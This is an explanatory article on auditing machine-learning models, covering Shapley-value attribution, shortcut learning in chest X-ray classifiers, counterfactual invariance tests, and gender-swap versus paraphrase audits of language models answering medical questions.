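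Janzing and colleagues give an example with two inputs, x1 and x2, which are always equal and are 1 in half the cases. The program returns x1 and ignores x2. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average. Suppose the expected output is calculated only from cases that match the inputs learned so far. Learning x2 first then reveals x1 and raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, while learning x2 second adds nothing. The average of these two effects is 0.25, so x2 gets half the credit although the program never uses it. If the unknown inputs are instead drawn from their overall distribution, x2 gets no credit. Janzing and colleagues conclude that using matching cases is the wrong choice for explaining a program.

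Chen and colleagues agree in the case of loan applicants, where they want explanations "true to the model", but not in the search for genes, where they want them "true to the data". They also see a use for giving credit to features that the model doesn't take as inputs. Using a health survey of 25,535 people, they trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index was not an input, but the method that uses matching cases gave it credit because it is correlated with the inputs. If the missing feature were race, such credit could show that the model depends on race indirectly, though they note that a simple analysis of correlations could show this too.

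In the invented hospital, averaging over matching cases gives the death rates in the records, 4.2% with asthma and 10.3% without. This method is true to the data, and the difference of −6.1 percentage points is an association. The average that Janzing and colleagues recommend for explaining the program is true to the model. It gives −4 points, which is also the effect of asthma under usual care, because the two match when the back-door conditions hold.

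Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning*, attribute the dispute to confusing two goals, model audit and scientific inference. An auditor distrusts the model and checks it against known facts or legal and ethical norms. Because the auditor wants to know how the program behaves, testing it on combinations of features that never occur can be useful. A scientist who has enough confidence in the model uses it to learn about the world, and unrealistic inputs can mislead them.

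They argue that a model can reliably answer a question about the data if a perfect predictor could answer it. They call a method that extracts such an answer a property descriptor. In their example, a neural network predicts Portuguese students' mathematics grades from all the available information about them. To see how mathematics grades vary with grades in Portuguese, they average the network's predictions over students with the same Portuguese grade, then estimate the uncertainty. The result is reliable for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17 out of 20, but less so outside that range, where there are few students.

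The answer is still an association, so it does not show whether tutoring in Portuguese would improve a student's mathematics. Freiesleben and colleagues say that showing this requires data from interventions or strong assumptions that researchers cannot test, and they cite the back-door result as one case where such assumptions are enough. They also advise against using a model when there is a more reliable way to get the answer. In the invented hospital, for example, that would mean counting the deaths.

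These positions are compatible, because one is about explaining a program and the other is about learning from data. Researchers can learn something about the world from a model, as when the surprising asthma rule led the project's doctors to an explanation. But neither approach shows what would happen to patients with asthma if they did not receive intensive care.

### Recent work that mixes the two goals

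*ExplainerPFN* (Fonseca and Stoyanovich, 2026) presents a network that estimates Shapley values from a table of inputs and a model's predictions, without access to the model. The network was trained on artificial tables for which the values could be calculated. The motivating examples are a rejected loan applicant who wants to know why, and people who want to check that a model doesn't distinguish by race or gender. Both examples concern the model, but Fonseca and Stoyanovich describe their estimates as true to the data.

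They acknowledge that models with identical predictions can have different Shapley values, and aim for the average over plausible models. This is a serious limit for an audit. Suppose that x2 in the example above is a protected attribute and x1 is an income band that always coincides with it. A program that returns x1 and a program that returns x2 make the same predictions for every applicant in the table. Any method that uses only the table and the predictions must give both programs the same explanation, even though only one uses the protected attribute. In real data the two inputs would sometimes differ, and those cases would provide some evidence, but there may be few of them. An auditor who can query the program could tell which input it uses by changing x2 alone.

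Even warnings about the problem can leave unclear which effect is meant. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of methods for dividing credit among inputs, calls the confusion of association and causation "a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes domains". It defines a feature's causal effect as the change in the prediction under an intervention on that feature, but then says that most methods measure causal effects only under assumptions about the process that generated the data. Janzing and colleagues showed that editing the inputs reveals an effect on the prediction without any such assumptions. The assumptions are needed if the intervention is on the patient, whose wheezing and blood gases would change along with the asthma, or if the effect is on the patient's survival.

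## Chest X-rays: deciding whether a classifier relies on a shortcut

The pneumonia model in the last section had an asthma term that doctors could read. Networks that diagnose disease from X-ray images have no such terms. An X-ray also shows things other than the lungs, such as tubes, printed text, the patient's posture and the metal token that marks the left or right side. Some of these are correlated with disease in the training images.

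To call a marker a shortcut, an auditor has to establish that it affects the classifier's output. The auditor also needs a claim about the world, either that the marker does not affect the label or that its link with the label will not hold where the classifier will be used. Testing the classifier can establish the effect on its output, but the claim about the world has to come from knowledge of medicine and of how hospitals take X-rays.

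In diagnosis, showing that a marker does not affect the disease isn't enough to show that it is a shortcut, because real signs of disease, like the symptoms in the synthetic patients' posts, don't affect it either. Pneumonia produces shadows on the lung in every hospital, while a metal token appears with pneumonia only where local habits happen to pair them.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

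*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's hospitals. The labels recorded pneumonia in 1.2% of the NIH images, 34.2% of Mount Sinai's and 1.0% of Indiana's. The researchers trained the same type of network on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and used Indiana's only for testing. The table gives the AUC, which here is the probability that an image with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without.

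| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals has an AUC of 0.931 on their pooled images, but within each hospital it does about as well as a network trained there alone. Its higher pooled AUC comes from comparing patients at different hospitals. Mount Sinai supplied about 92% of the pooled test images with pneumonia, and the NIH about 80% of those without. Roughly three quarters of the pairs behind the pooled AUC therefore compare a Mount Sinai patient who has pneumonia with an NIH patient who doesn't. Since the network ranked only 73% to 81% of pairs from a single hospital correctly, it must have ranked at least 97% of these Mount Sinai–NIH pairs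 correctly to reach 0.931. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient had a pooled AUC of 0.861.

The network's score fell from 0.931 to 0.815 in Indiana because the benefit of telling hospitals apart didn't carry over. The fall doesn't indicate a loss of skill, since 0.815 is slightly above the network's score inside either training hospital. A drop in accuracy at a new hospital is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut, but it doesn't prove that there is one.

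A separate network correctly identified the hospital for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. The metal tokens revealed the hospital, but cropping them out would not have hidden it, because on average 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify it with 95% certainty.

This shows only that the information is in the images. To find out whether pneumonia networks use it, Zech and colleagues assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Every set had an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, but the share of cases from each hospital varied. The last column shows the calculated performance of ranking patients by hospital alone.

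| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | AUC at the two hospitals | AUC in Indiana | Hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 | 0.76 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 | 0.71 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 | 0.50 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 | 0.71 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 | 0.76 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia in the training data, the better the networks did on images from the hospitals they were trained on. All four networks with uneven training data did worse in Indiana than the balanced one. The training sets were designed to differ only in this way, so the networks must have used signs of which hospital an image came from. The individual Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of the images there showed pneumonia. The experiment varies the training data rather than the image, so it shows that networks learn to use the hospital but doesn't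 measure how much the hospital changes any one prediction.

In the world, knowing that a patient was scanned at Mount Sinai, in New York, does help predict the patient's pneumonia label. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, and its labels counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility. A network would be right to use the hospital as long as its patients came from those two places in the same proportions. The hospital is still a shortcut because nobody builds a pneumonia detector to infer the disease from where a patient was scanned.

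### COVID-19 and side markers

Early COVID-19 datasets were close to the worst possible case for shortcuts, because the positive and negative images often came from different sources. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reproduced the usual approach by combining 408 images from a collection of COVID-19 X-rays, mostly from scientific publications, with 112,120 older images from the NIH. They built a second dataset from hospitals in one Spanish region, hoping for fewer differences between the sources. Then they trained networks on each dataset and tested them on the other.

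DeGrave and colleagues report that the two groups of networks had AUCs of 0.992 and 0.995 on new images from their own dataset, but 0.76 and 0.70 respectively on the other dataset. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the networks lost about half or more of their apparent skill. The loss was as large for simpler networks, and for networks whose positive test labels covered only patients in whom a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. The last result makes it unlikely that the two datasets merely defined the disease differently.

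To identify the shortcuts, the researchers first made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that contribute most to an output. The maps often highlighted side markers, arrows and the edges of the image. The researchers then edited images by hand, in one case swapping the side markers of a COVID-19 image and a negative one. The log-odds of COVID-19 fell from 10.00 to 4.37 for the positive image and rose from −13.86 to −0.01 for the negative one. The predicted probability therefore stayed at about 99% for the positive image but rose from about one in a million to about one in two for the negative one.

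Any edit might disturb a network, so DeGrave and colleagues also exchanged 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image. Exchanging the markers had a significantly larger effect. Moving a negative patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they usually were in the COVID-19 images, raised the log-odds from −11.24 to −4.77. These figures are effects on the model for single images, so they don't show how often a marker would change a diagnosis. The audit covered hundreds of networks by the time *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in 2021, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.

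The style of a side marker depends on the hospital's equipment and habits, not on infection, so it is easy to rule out as a medical sign of COVID-19. But even the external AUCs may overstate how well the classifier detects the disease. DeGrave and colleagues showed that a network can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed through the chest from the front or the back, just as well in new hospitals. If either is correlated with COVID-19 in both datasets, a classifier can use it and still pass an external test.

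Other researchers test the data instead of the classifier. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that look for a particular kind of clue, such as image sharpness. The study found sharpness and contrast clues in COVIDx, a dataset compiled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Finding such a clue shows that a classifier could learn it, but not whether a given classifier did.

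### Drains in images of collapsed lungs

Air between the lung and the chest wall can make the lung collapse, and doctors commonly treat this by inserting a drain. Many archived X-rays of collapsed lungs therefore show a drain, which is there because a doctor had already diagnosed the collapse.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on the NIH images. A radiologist reviewing its errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain, then marked the drains in the test images and found that 80% of the collapsed lungs had one. The network's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. Patients without a drain are the ones who need the diagnosis, since an untreated collapsed lung can kill.

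The researchers didn't test this network at another hospital, and doing so might not have revealed the problem, because doctors everywhere use drains. Zech and colleagues warned that a network using such a clue could generalise well and still be of little use. In an emergency department, the network might miss a collapsed lung that hasn't been diagnosed, because the patient doesn't have a drain yet.

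The gap between 0.94 and 0.77 is weaker evidence of a model effect than the marker swaps. If doctors mostly drain large collapses, which are easier to see, a network that ignored drains would show a gap too. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) adds some support for a model effect. A classifier for collapsed lungs had significantly different AUCs for men and women in a test set where drains were unevenly distributed between the sexes. After the researchers balanced the data for drains, the difference was no longer significant, and they attributed much of it to the drains. This is still a comparison between groups of patients. Erasing the drain from an image or drawing one in would be a more direct test.

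A drain can also affect the classifier and the patient in opposite directions. Adding a drain to an image raises the score of a network that uses drains, even though inserting one in a patient helps the lung expand again. An auditor must decide which change the test is meant to represent.

### Invariance tests and sensitivity tests

DeGrave and colleagues' marker swap is an invariance test, which changes something that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. A sensitivity test changes something that should matter and checks that the output changes too. For example, an editor might add a shadow to a healthy lung and expect the pneumonia score to rise.

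Both tests assume something about the concept's effect on the world, because the correct label determines how the output should respond to an edit. An invariance test assumes that the edit does not affect the correct label, and a sensitivity test assumes that it does. If the assumption is wrong, the test fails a good classifier or passes a bad one. For example, if the editor draws a drain over an unchanged lung, the output should not change. If the edited image instead shows the patient after successful treatment, the score for a collapsed lung should fall.

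Invariance tests and sensitivity tests are both needed. A program that gives every X-ray the same diagnosis passes every invariance test, and one that responds to side markers as well as shadows may still pass every sensitivity test.

### Audits of newer medical models

Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *RoentMod*, ran both tests at once on four pretrained X-ray models. Their image generator added one disease at a time to healthy X-rays. Adding a disease should raise its score without changing the scores for unrelated diseases, but in all four models the other scores changed too. Even in the least affected model, adding a lung mass raised the scores for every other disease. Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models treat signs of one disease as evidence of another.

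Part of this may be correct behaviour, because the generator added more than the researchers asked for. Radiologists saw an enlarged heart in 92% of the images meant to show only fluid in the lungs, and in 35–50% of the images for the other diseases. A model that raised its score for an enlarged heart in those images was right. The invariance test is valid only when the world effect is zero, and for these edits it wasn't always zero.

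Training a network on both real and edited images reduced the unwanted changes and raised the AUC by 1–11% for five of six diseases in tests on outside data. But because each edited image had only one added disease, the network learned to lower its scores for other diseases when one disease was present, a new shortcut in the opposite direction.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) audited eight open-weight systems, mostly models that answer written questions about an X-ray. They kept the question and replaced the X-ray with another patient's. A correct answer should stay the same if the new patient has the same label for the disease being asked about, and change if the label is the opposite.

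LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, answered "yes" to every question, so it got a perfect score on the invariance test but failed the sensitivity test completely. Mistral-Small-4 changed 15% of its correct answers when the label changed and 14% when it didn't. Four other systems used the image but changed only 48–60% of their correct answers when the label reversed. On 200 cases with equal numbers of each label, the systems got 50–73% right, while two radiologists got 86% and 82%.

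Much of this did not show up in ordinary accuracy. A language model that received only the question got 92% right on a set where the disease was always present, because it nearly always answered "yes".

These swaps measure whether an answer follows the disease, but they don't identify which marker it follows instead. The new X-ray differs from the old one in everything, including the patient's build and the scanner, so an answer that changes after a same-label swap could be a mistake caused by a harder image. The systems also seemed to follow the label less closely on questions where all the X-rays had the same view. The difference between the two rates of changed answers was 16–34 points on those questions, compared with 23–42 overall. This could reflect some reliance on the view, although the questions were not the same.

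Recent medical models can thus rely on shortcuts in the image or neglect the image. The audits cover models that researchers could download or query freely, so they don't show how common either problem is in the strongest commercial systems. They can also miss clues that nobody has thought of. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that the usual comparison of groups in the records cannot detect problems caused by unrecorded properties of the image signal.

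### How the causal direction changes the test

Sometimes nobody can edit the images, and an auditor has only predictions, labels and a record of the marker. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, worked out what such data can reveal. Write Z for the marker and X(z) for the input as it would have been with the marker set to z. A classifier f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

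f(X(z)) = f(X(z′))

for every input and every pair of values z and z′. This is stricter than a model effect of zero, in which opposite changes can cancel.

Nobody observes the same input with both markers, but ordinary data can still show that a classifier isn't invariant to the marker. Veitch and colleagues divide the input into parts according to what they cause and what causes them. An invariant classifier can use only the part that the marker doesn't influence, such as the lungs. Whether its predictions should be correlated with the marker depends on how the label connects the lungs and the marker.

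If the label causes the input, as a disease causes shadows on an X-ray, an invariant classifier's predictions must be independent of the marker given the label. Among patients with the disease, those with and without the marker should have the same distribution of scores, and the same holds among patients without the disease. Across all patients, scores may still differ between those with and without the marker, because the marker is correlated with the disease.

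The check is different if the input causes the label. Suppose the label is whether a doctor who looks at the X-ray orders a further scan, and some hospitals order more scans than others. The hospital then affects both the marker and the label. An invariant classifier's predictions must be independent of the marker, but they need not be independent of it given the label. An order can result from a shadow or from the hospital's tendency to order scans, so among patients with an order, those from hospitals that order more scans are less likely to have a shadow.

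An invented example shows both. Hospital A marks its X-rays with a metal token and hospital B with a printed letter. The classifier ignores the markers and flags any image with a visible shadow. In the first task, half of A's patients and a tenth of B's have pneumonia, and shadows appear on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of the others. In the second task, half of the images at each hospital have a shadow. Hospital A orders a scan for 90% of images with a shadow and 50% of those without. Hospital B orders one for 50% of images with a shadow and 10% of those without.

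| Images flagged by the classifier | Pneumonia, A | Pneumonia, B | Scan ordered, A | Scan ordered, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 45% | 17% | 50% | 50% |
| Label positive | 80% | 80% | 64% | 83% |
| Label negative | 10% | 10% | 17% | 36% |

The same harmless classifier fails the outright check in the pneumonia task and the check given the label in the scan task. An auditor who picks the wrong check would mistakenly conclude that it uses the markers.

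The outright check also requires that the data are not selected by marker and label together, as they would be if an archive kept only B's images that led to a scan. Veitch and colleagues show that the check given the label applies again if the data are selected this way, the marker and label have no common cause, and the link between them is purely spurious.

The causal direction between a chest X-ray and its label isn't always clear. In the Spanish COVID-19 data, the labels came from laboratory tests, which detect the disease whatever the X-ray looks like. The NIH and Mount Sinai pneumonia labels came from software that read radiologists' reports, which radiologists write after looking at the image. An auditor can treat the report as a record of the disease, so that the label causes the image, or as a reaction to the image, so that the image causes the label. The classifier's predictions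 can't show which description is right.

Veitch and colleagues tested the theory on Amazon product reviews. They altered the words "the" and "a" to carry a marker that was correlated with the star rating in the training data. Since people write a review to explain their rating, the label causes the text. Penalising the network for depending on the marker given the label cut the share of predictions that flipped with the marker to 1.4%. Penalising dependence without conditioning on the label got the share no lower than 2.8% and greatly reduced accuracy. In another experiment with reviews, a penalty that didn't match the causal direction made the network more sensitive to the words it was meant to ignore. In *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, Janizek, Erion and colleagues (2020) trained a pneumonia classifier to be invariant to the view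 from which the X-ray was taken, and it did better at outside hospitals than a standard classifier.

Passing the correct check doesn't prove invariance. The check compares distributions of scores, whereas invariance requires that each image's score stay the same when the token changes. If the token raised the scores of half the patients and lowered those of the other half by the same amount, the two distributions could be identical. The check can also miss a real effect if the auditor's graph omits a common cause of the token and the image. *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* (2023) describes the independence that the check tests as one of the only testable consequences of invariance, so an auditor without edited images has few other tests available.

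Failing the check doesn't prove that the classifier relies on the marker either, unless the causal graph is right. The theory assumes that the part of the image unaffected by the marker is linked to the marker only through the label or not at all. Mount Sinai's inpatients had pneumonia more often than the NIH's patients, and their cases may also have been more severe. If so, a classifier that used only the lungs would give higher scores at Mount Sinai even among patients with pneumonia.

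### Race that is present and race that is used

When the marker is a protected attribute, the same formulas are fairness criteria. Veitch and colleagues note that counterfactual invariance becomes counterfactual fairness, unconditional independence becomes demographic parity, and independence given the label becomes equalised odds. An auditor who wants to know whether an X-ray classifier uses race therefore faces all the difficulties above, and also has to ask how an image shows race at all.

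Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, showed that networks can predict a patient's self-reported race from images such as chest X-rays (*Possible Bias in Supervised Deep Learning Algorithms for CT Lung Nodule Detection* summarises an earlier version of the work). The predictions remained accurate on data from elsewhere, drew on every region of the image, and worked even on images so degraded that experts could not recognise them as medical. Differences in age or tissue density did not explain them. In heart ultrasound videos, however, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well but race poorly, and that their race predictions apparently relied on other characteristics that differ between racial groups.

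A disease classifier could use race in this way without anyone noticing. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, replied that it is still unclear how to establish whether a model uses such information. They explored several methods, including resampling the test set so that groups are comparable and training one network on disease and race together. Their point is that information can be present inside a network without affecting its output. The same point held for colour in the bar networks and for the hospital in Zech and colleagues' images.

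*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* varies how strongly a network encodes the attribute and checks whether its fairness measures change too. It tries this on X-rays and skin images. If the gaps between groups grow as the encoding gets stronger, the network is probably using the attribute or something close to it.

In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether six pretrained image models encode 24 patient characteristics and whether disease classifiers use them. They predicted each characteristic from each model's internal representation of an X-ray. They then removed the part of that characteristic that a linear formula could recover, retrained a simple disease classifier on the remainder, and measured how far the AUC fell.

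| Characteristic | AUC for predicting it from the representation | Fall in disease AUC after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 0.942 | below 0.001 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.83 | 0.0015 |
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.018 |

The representation contains more information about sex and race than about heart failure, but the classifiers lost more accuracy when heart failure was removed from it. How strongly a characteristic was associated with the diseases explained about half of the variation in these losses.

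This is good evidence that race adds little accuracy, but not that it has no model effect. Kim and colleagues retrained the classifier after each removal, so it could replace race with correlated features. Outputs for individual patients can also change while the AUC stays the same. The removal was also incomplete, since a nonlinear network could still predict race from the remainder with an AUC of 0.91. Kim and colleagues describe their measure as an association, not as proof that the model does or does not rely on an attribute. When they used a nonlinear removal method, race and sex again mattered least of the five characteristics they tried.

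A small loss of accuracy also doesn't mean that the classifiers work equally well for everyone. Across nine models, the AUC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average, at least 30 times the loss from removing race. The model with the smallest gap was among those that lost the most without race. Removing race together with the heart conditions associated with it did not narrow the gap, which instead followed how common each disease was in each group. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* argued that encoding attributes leads to fairness gaps. That study examined networks trained on the diseases themselves, while Kim and colleagues put simple classifiers on top of fixed representations, so both results may hold for the models studied.

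## Patient gender in medical questions: when some reliance is correct

A classifier that labels the mood of a sentence has no reason to rely on a person's name, since changing Sara to Dan should not change the label. In medicine, a patient's sex changes the probability of many diagnoses, and a model that ignored it would often be wrong. Hiring laws may forbid the use of sex whatever the facts, but an auditor of a medical model has to ask how much the model should rely on sex, given the facts.

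### Chest pain in men and women

Bing, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Validation of European Society of Cardiology pre-test probabilities*, used data from a British trial in which 1,613 patients with chest pain had a CT scan of the arteries that supply the heart. The scans showed who had obstructive coronary disease, a severe narrowing of these arteries. A 2019 European guideline estimates the probability of this disease from the patient's age, sex and type of pain. It recommends further tests when the probability is above 15% and leaves them optional between 5% and 15%.

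Pain counts as typical angina if it is constricting, comes on with exertion and stops within five minutes of rest or medication. Atypical angina has two of these features, and non-anginal pain has one or none. The table covers patients in their sixties.

| Type of pain | Men with the disease | Women with the disease | Women minus men, in points | Guideline, men | Guideline, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
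| Typical | 53% | 27% | −26 | 44% | 16% |
| Atypical | 37% | 6% | −31 | 26% | 11% |
| Non-anginal | 17% | 9% | −9 | 22% | 6% |

Suppose a model estimates the probability of this disease for a 65-year-old man with typical angina. If someone changes "man" to "woman" in the file and nothing else, the estimate should fall by about 26 percentage points. No change would be an error, and so would a fall of 50 points. The trial scanned only 146 such men and 89 such women, so the true difference could be about 12 points higher or lower.

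The 26-point difference is an association between sex and disease among patients of similar age with the same kind of pain. It would equal the world effect of sex only under the back-door conditions from the pneumonia example. For instance, if doctors referred women with milder pain to these clinics, that alone would lower the women's rate. A model that predicts disease in the same clinics should still use the difference, because it only has to predict who is ill.

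The correct effect of gender also depends on the question. Under the guideline, both the man and the woman with typical angina should have further tests, so a model asked whether to test should give the same answer for both. With atypical angina, the answer should be "recommended" for the man and "optional" for the woman.

The correct effect of sex also depends on the other evidence in the file. With typical angina, a woman's odds of having the disease are about a third of a man's. If further findings that are equally informative for both sexes raise the man's probability to 98%, the woman's is 94%, and the correct effect shrinks to 4 percentage points. *Great debate* describes a disagreement among cardiologists over a newer estimate that takes risk factors into account. That estimate could change the correct effect again.

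### Gender swaps and paraphrases

Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, studied cases in which the patient's gender should not affect the answer. They took 919 diagnosis questions in which gender does not matter clinically from MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions based on medical licensing exams, and swapped every gendered word. An 8-billion-parameter version of the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of the questions.

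Yang and colleagues also had another language model reword one random sentence of each original question without changing its meaning. This flipped 14.1% of the answers. The difference between the two rates is about seven questions, which is compatible with chance (p = 0.27).

Every edit that changes the patient's gender also changes the wording, and a model may react to the new wording itself, as with the names in the mood sentences. Because the same gender swap can be worded in different ways, it breaks the assumption that a treatment comes in a single version. The paraphrase serves as a placebo because it changes the text but not the patient.

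For a fair comparison, the gender swap and the paraphrase have to change about the same amount of text. When Yang and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B whether patients could look after themselves at home, paraphrases that changed 5% of the text flipped 6% of the answers, and paraphrases that changed 60% flipped 14%. They therefore aimed to keep the share of text changed by each paraphrase within half a percentage point of the share changed by its gender swap. In a post by a 28-year-old woman whose arms hurt when she sneezes, the gender swap changes one of 58 tokens (words or parts of words), and the paraphrase also changes one, replacing "somewhat" with "fairly".

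Write x for the original text, x_g for the version with the gender swapped, x_p for the paraphrase and d for a distance between two outputs. The quantity of interest is then the excess movement

E[d(f(x), f(x_g)) − d(f(x), f(x_p))].

The distance can be 1 when the answer flips and 0 when it doesn't. It can also be the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares the probabilities of all the answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The divergence is above 0 if the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, even though the answer stays the same.

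*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of language models in emergency triage, splits the bundle differently. One edit changes the gender but keeps the name, while another keeps the gender but replaces the name with one typical of the same gender and race, such as changing Keisha to Aaliyah. The audit also runs the same file repeatedly to measure how much the answers vary by chance.

### Movement in a consistent direction

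Excess movement ignores the sign of each change, as does the measure used for the mood sentences, so it can miss a consistent shift. Suppose paraphrasing raises the log-odds of a diagnosis by 0.5 in half the files and lowers them by 0.5 in the rest, while changing men to women lowers them by 0.5 in every file. The excess movement is then zero. Measuring the direction of the shift requires signed differences.

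Yang and colleagues measured it on short professional biographies, where a model had to decide whether the person was a professor or a nurse. They coded a swap to female as d = +1 and a swap to male as d = −1, and fitted

change in log-odds of "professor" = β × d + noise.

For two versions of the language model Qwen3, β was about −0.5, far outside what chance would produce. The gender swap flipped less than 1% more answers than the paraphrase, because the log-odds were usually so large that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed the answer. An auditor who only counted flips could easily have concluded that these models were unbiased.

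Whether −0.5 is the right size for the effect depends on the population. The biographies included equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses, so gender carried no information about occupation and the correct effect was zero. If women were instead 90% of nurses and 50% of professors, being a woman should lower the log-odds of "professor" by ln 9, or about 2.2, compared with being a man, and an effect of −0.5 would be much too small.

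Yang and colleagues test for excess movement and for direction, and they state that their method does not judge whether reliance is appropriate.

### MedPerturb

The paraphrase comparison changed the interpretation of an earlier result. For *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) excluded medical cases involving gendered conditions such as ovarian cancer, then edited the rest by swapping or removing the patient's gender, adding uncertain phrases, or making the language more colourful. Four language models and 36 medical students answered three yes-or-no questions about each case: whether the patient could manage at home, should be seen in person, or needed a test, referral or other resource. No student saw two versions of the same case.

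To measure stability, the researchers used the mutual information between the answers to the original and edited versions,

Σ P(a, b) ln[P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where a and b are the two answers. It is high when one answer tells you a lot about the other. It was higher for the students than for the models, and Gourabathina and colleagues concluded that gender and style influence models more than people.

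Mutual information is a poor guide to consistency when nearly all the answers are the same, and the models almost never recommended managing at home and almost always recommended extra resources. A model that answers "yes" to the same 99 of 100 cases in both versions never changes an answer, yet its mutual information is only 0.06. A student who answers "yes" to half the cases and changes 20% of the answers, equally often in each direction, scores 0.19. The students' higher scores could therefore come partly from their more varied answers.

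Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 of the cases and two sizes of Llama 3.1, this time with matched paraphrases. Four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two models gave 120 tests. Only five were significant after correction for the number of tests, all for colourful language in the smaller model and none for gender. The paraphrases for colourful language were sometimes much shorter than intended, which would make these five effects look somewhat larger than they are.

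They also compared each edit with repeated runs of the unchanged text. By that weaker standard, the gender swap had a significant effect on two of the three questions for the larger model. An auditor who accounted only for randomness in the model's answers would therefore have attributed to gender an effect that a matched paraphrase also produces.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

Gender may affect a model's answers even if swapping it does not flip significantly more of them than paraphrasing does. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MedQA, gender swaps flipped 0.8 percentage points more answers than paraphrases did. The published p-value implies a standard error of about 1.3 points, so the true excess could plausibly be anywhere from about −2 to +3 points. For a 70-billion-parameter model, gender swaps flipped 7.4% of answers and paraphrases 6.0%, a significant excess of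 1.4 points (p = 0.04). The smaller model's true excess could be just as large, but the larger model's is easier to detect because its answers vary less.

Yang and colleagues accept the point and advise reading such results as "indistinguishable from the paraphrase". They also argue that their tests can detect real effects. When they asked whether the patient was male, swapping the gender flipped 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's, and the tests detected this easily. In simulations, measures based on probabilities detected moderate effects that flip rates and mutual information missed. But a question about the patient's gender has the largest gender effect possible, and 100 cases is a small sample for detecting a small effect. Some paraphrases may also change the medical meaning slightly, which would raise the baseline and hide a real effect.

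An auditor who wants to show that the effect is negligible should decide beforehand how large an excess would matter, then check that the whole plausible range lies below that limit. The smaller model would pass with a limit of 5 points and fail with a limit of 2. Passing wouldn't make it a good diagnostic tool, since it changes its answer to about one question in seven after a harmless rewording.

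Another weakness of the non-significant results is that most concern unsigned movement, which ignores direction. Yang and colleagues also re-analysed 70 high-stakes decisions from an existing audit of discrimination. Changing the person from a man to a woman raised the log-odds of a favourable answer by 0.33 in the larger Llama model, but no measure of movement was significantly higher than for the paraphrase. They did not fit the signed regression to these decisions, so a consistent direction remains possible.

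### Evidence from prevalence

To judge whether the movement is the right size, an auditor needs an outside standard, such as how common a disease is in each sex. Krieger, Hameed and colleagues (2025) used one in *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms*, where they had OpenAI's GPT-4o write 1,000 cases of each of 15 heart and circulation conditions. It made 93% of the heart-attack patients men, compared with about 61% in American data, so the movement is in the right direction but too large. In a population with equal numbers of men and women, 61% would mean men have 1.6 times the women's risk, and 93% would mean about 13 times.

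However, a model that always writes a typical patient will exaggerate any majority without necessarily misjudging the risk for a particular patient. The same problem affects one of the tests in *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning by Large Language Models* (Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues, 2026). They removed the patient's sex from 50 cases and asked four models to guess it. All four labelled every psychiatry case female and every cardiology case male. If 55% of the patients with some condition are women, "female" is the best guess every time, so guessing it 100% of the time is weak evidence of a strong association.

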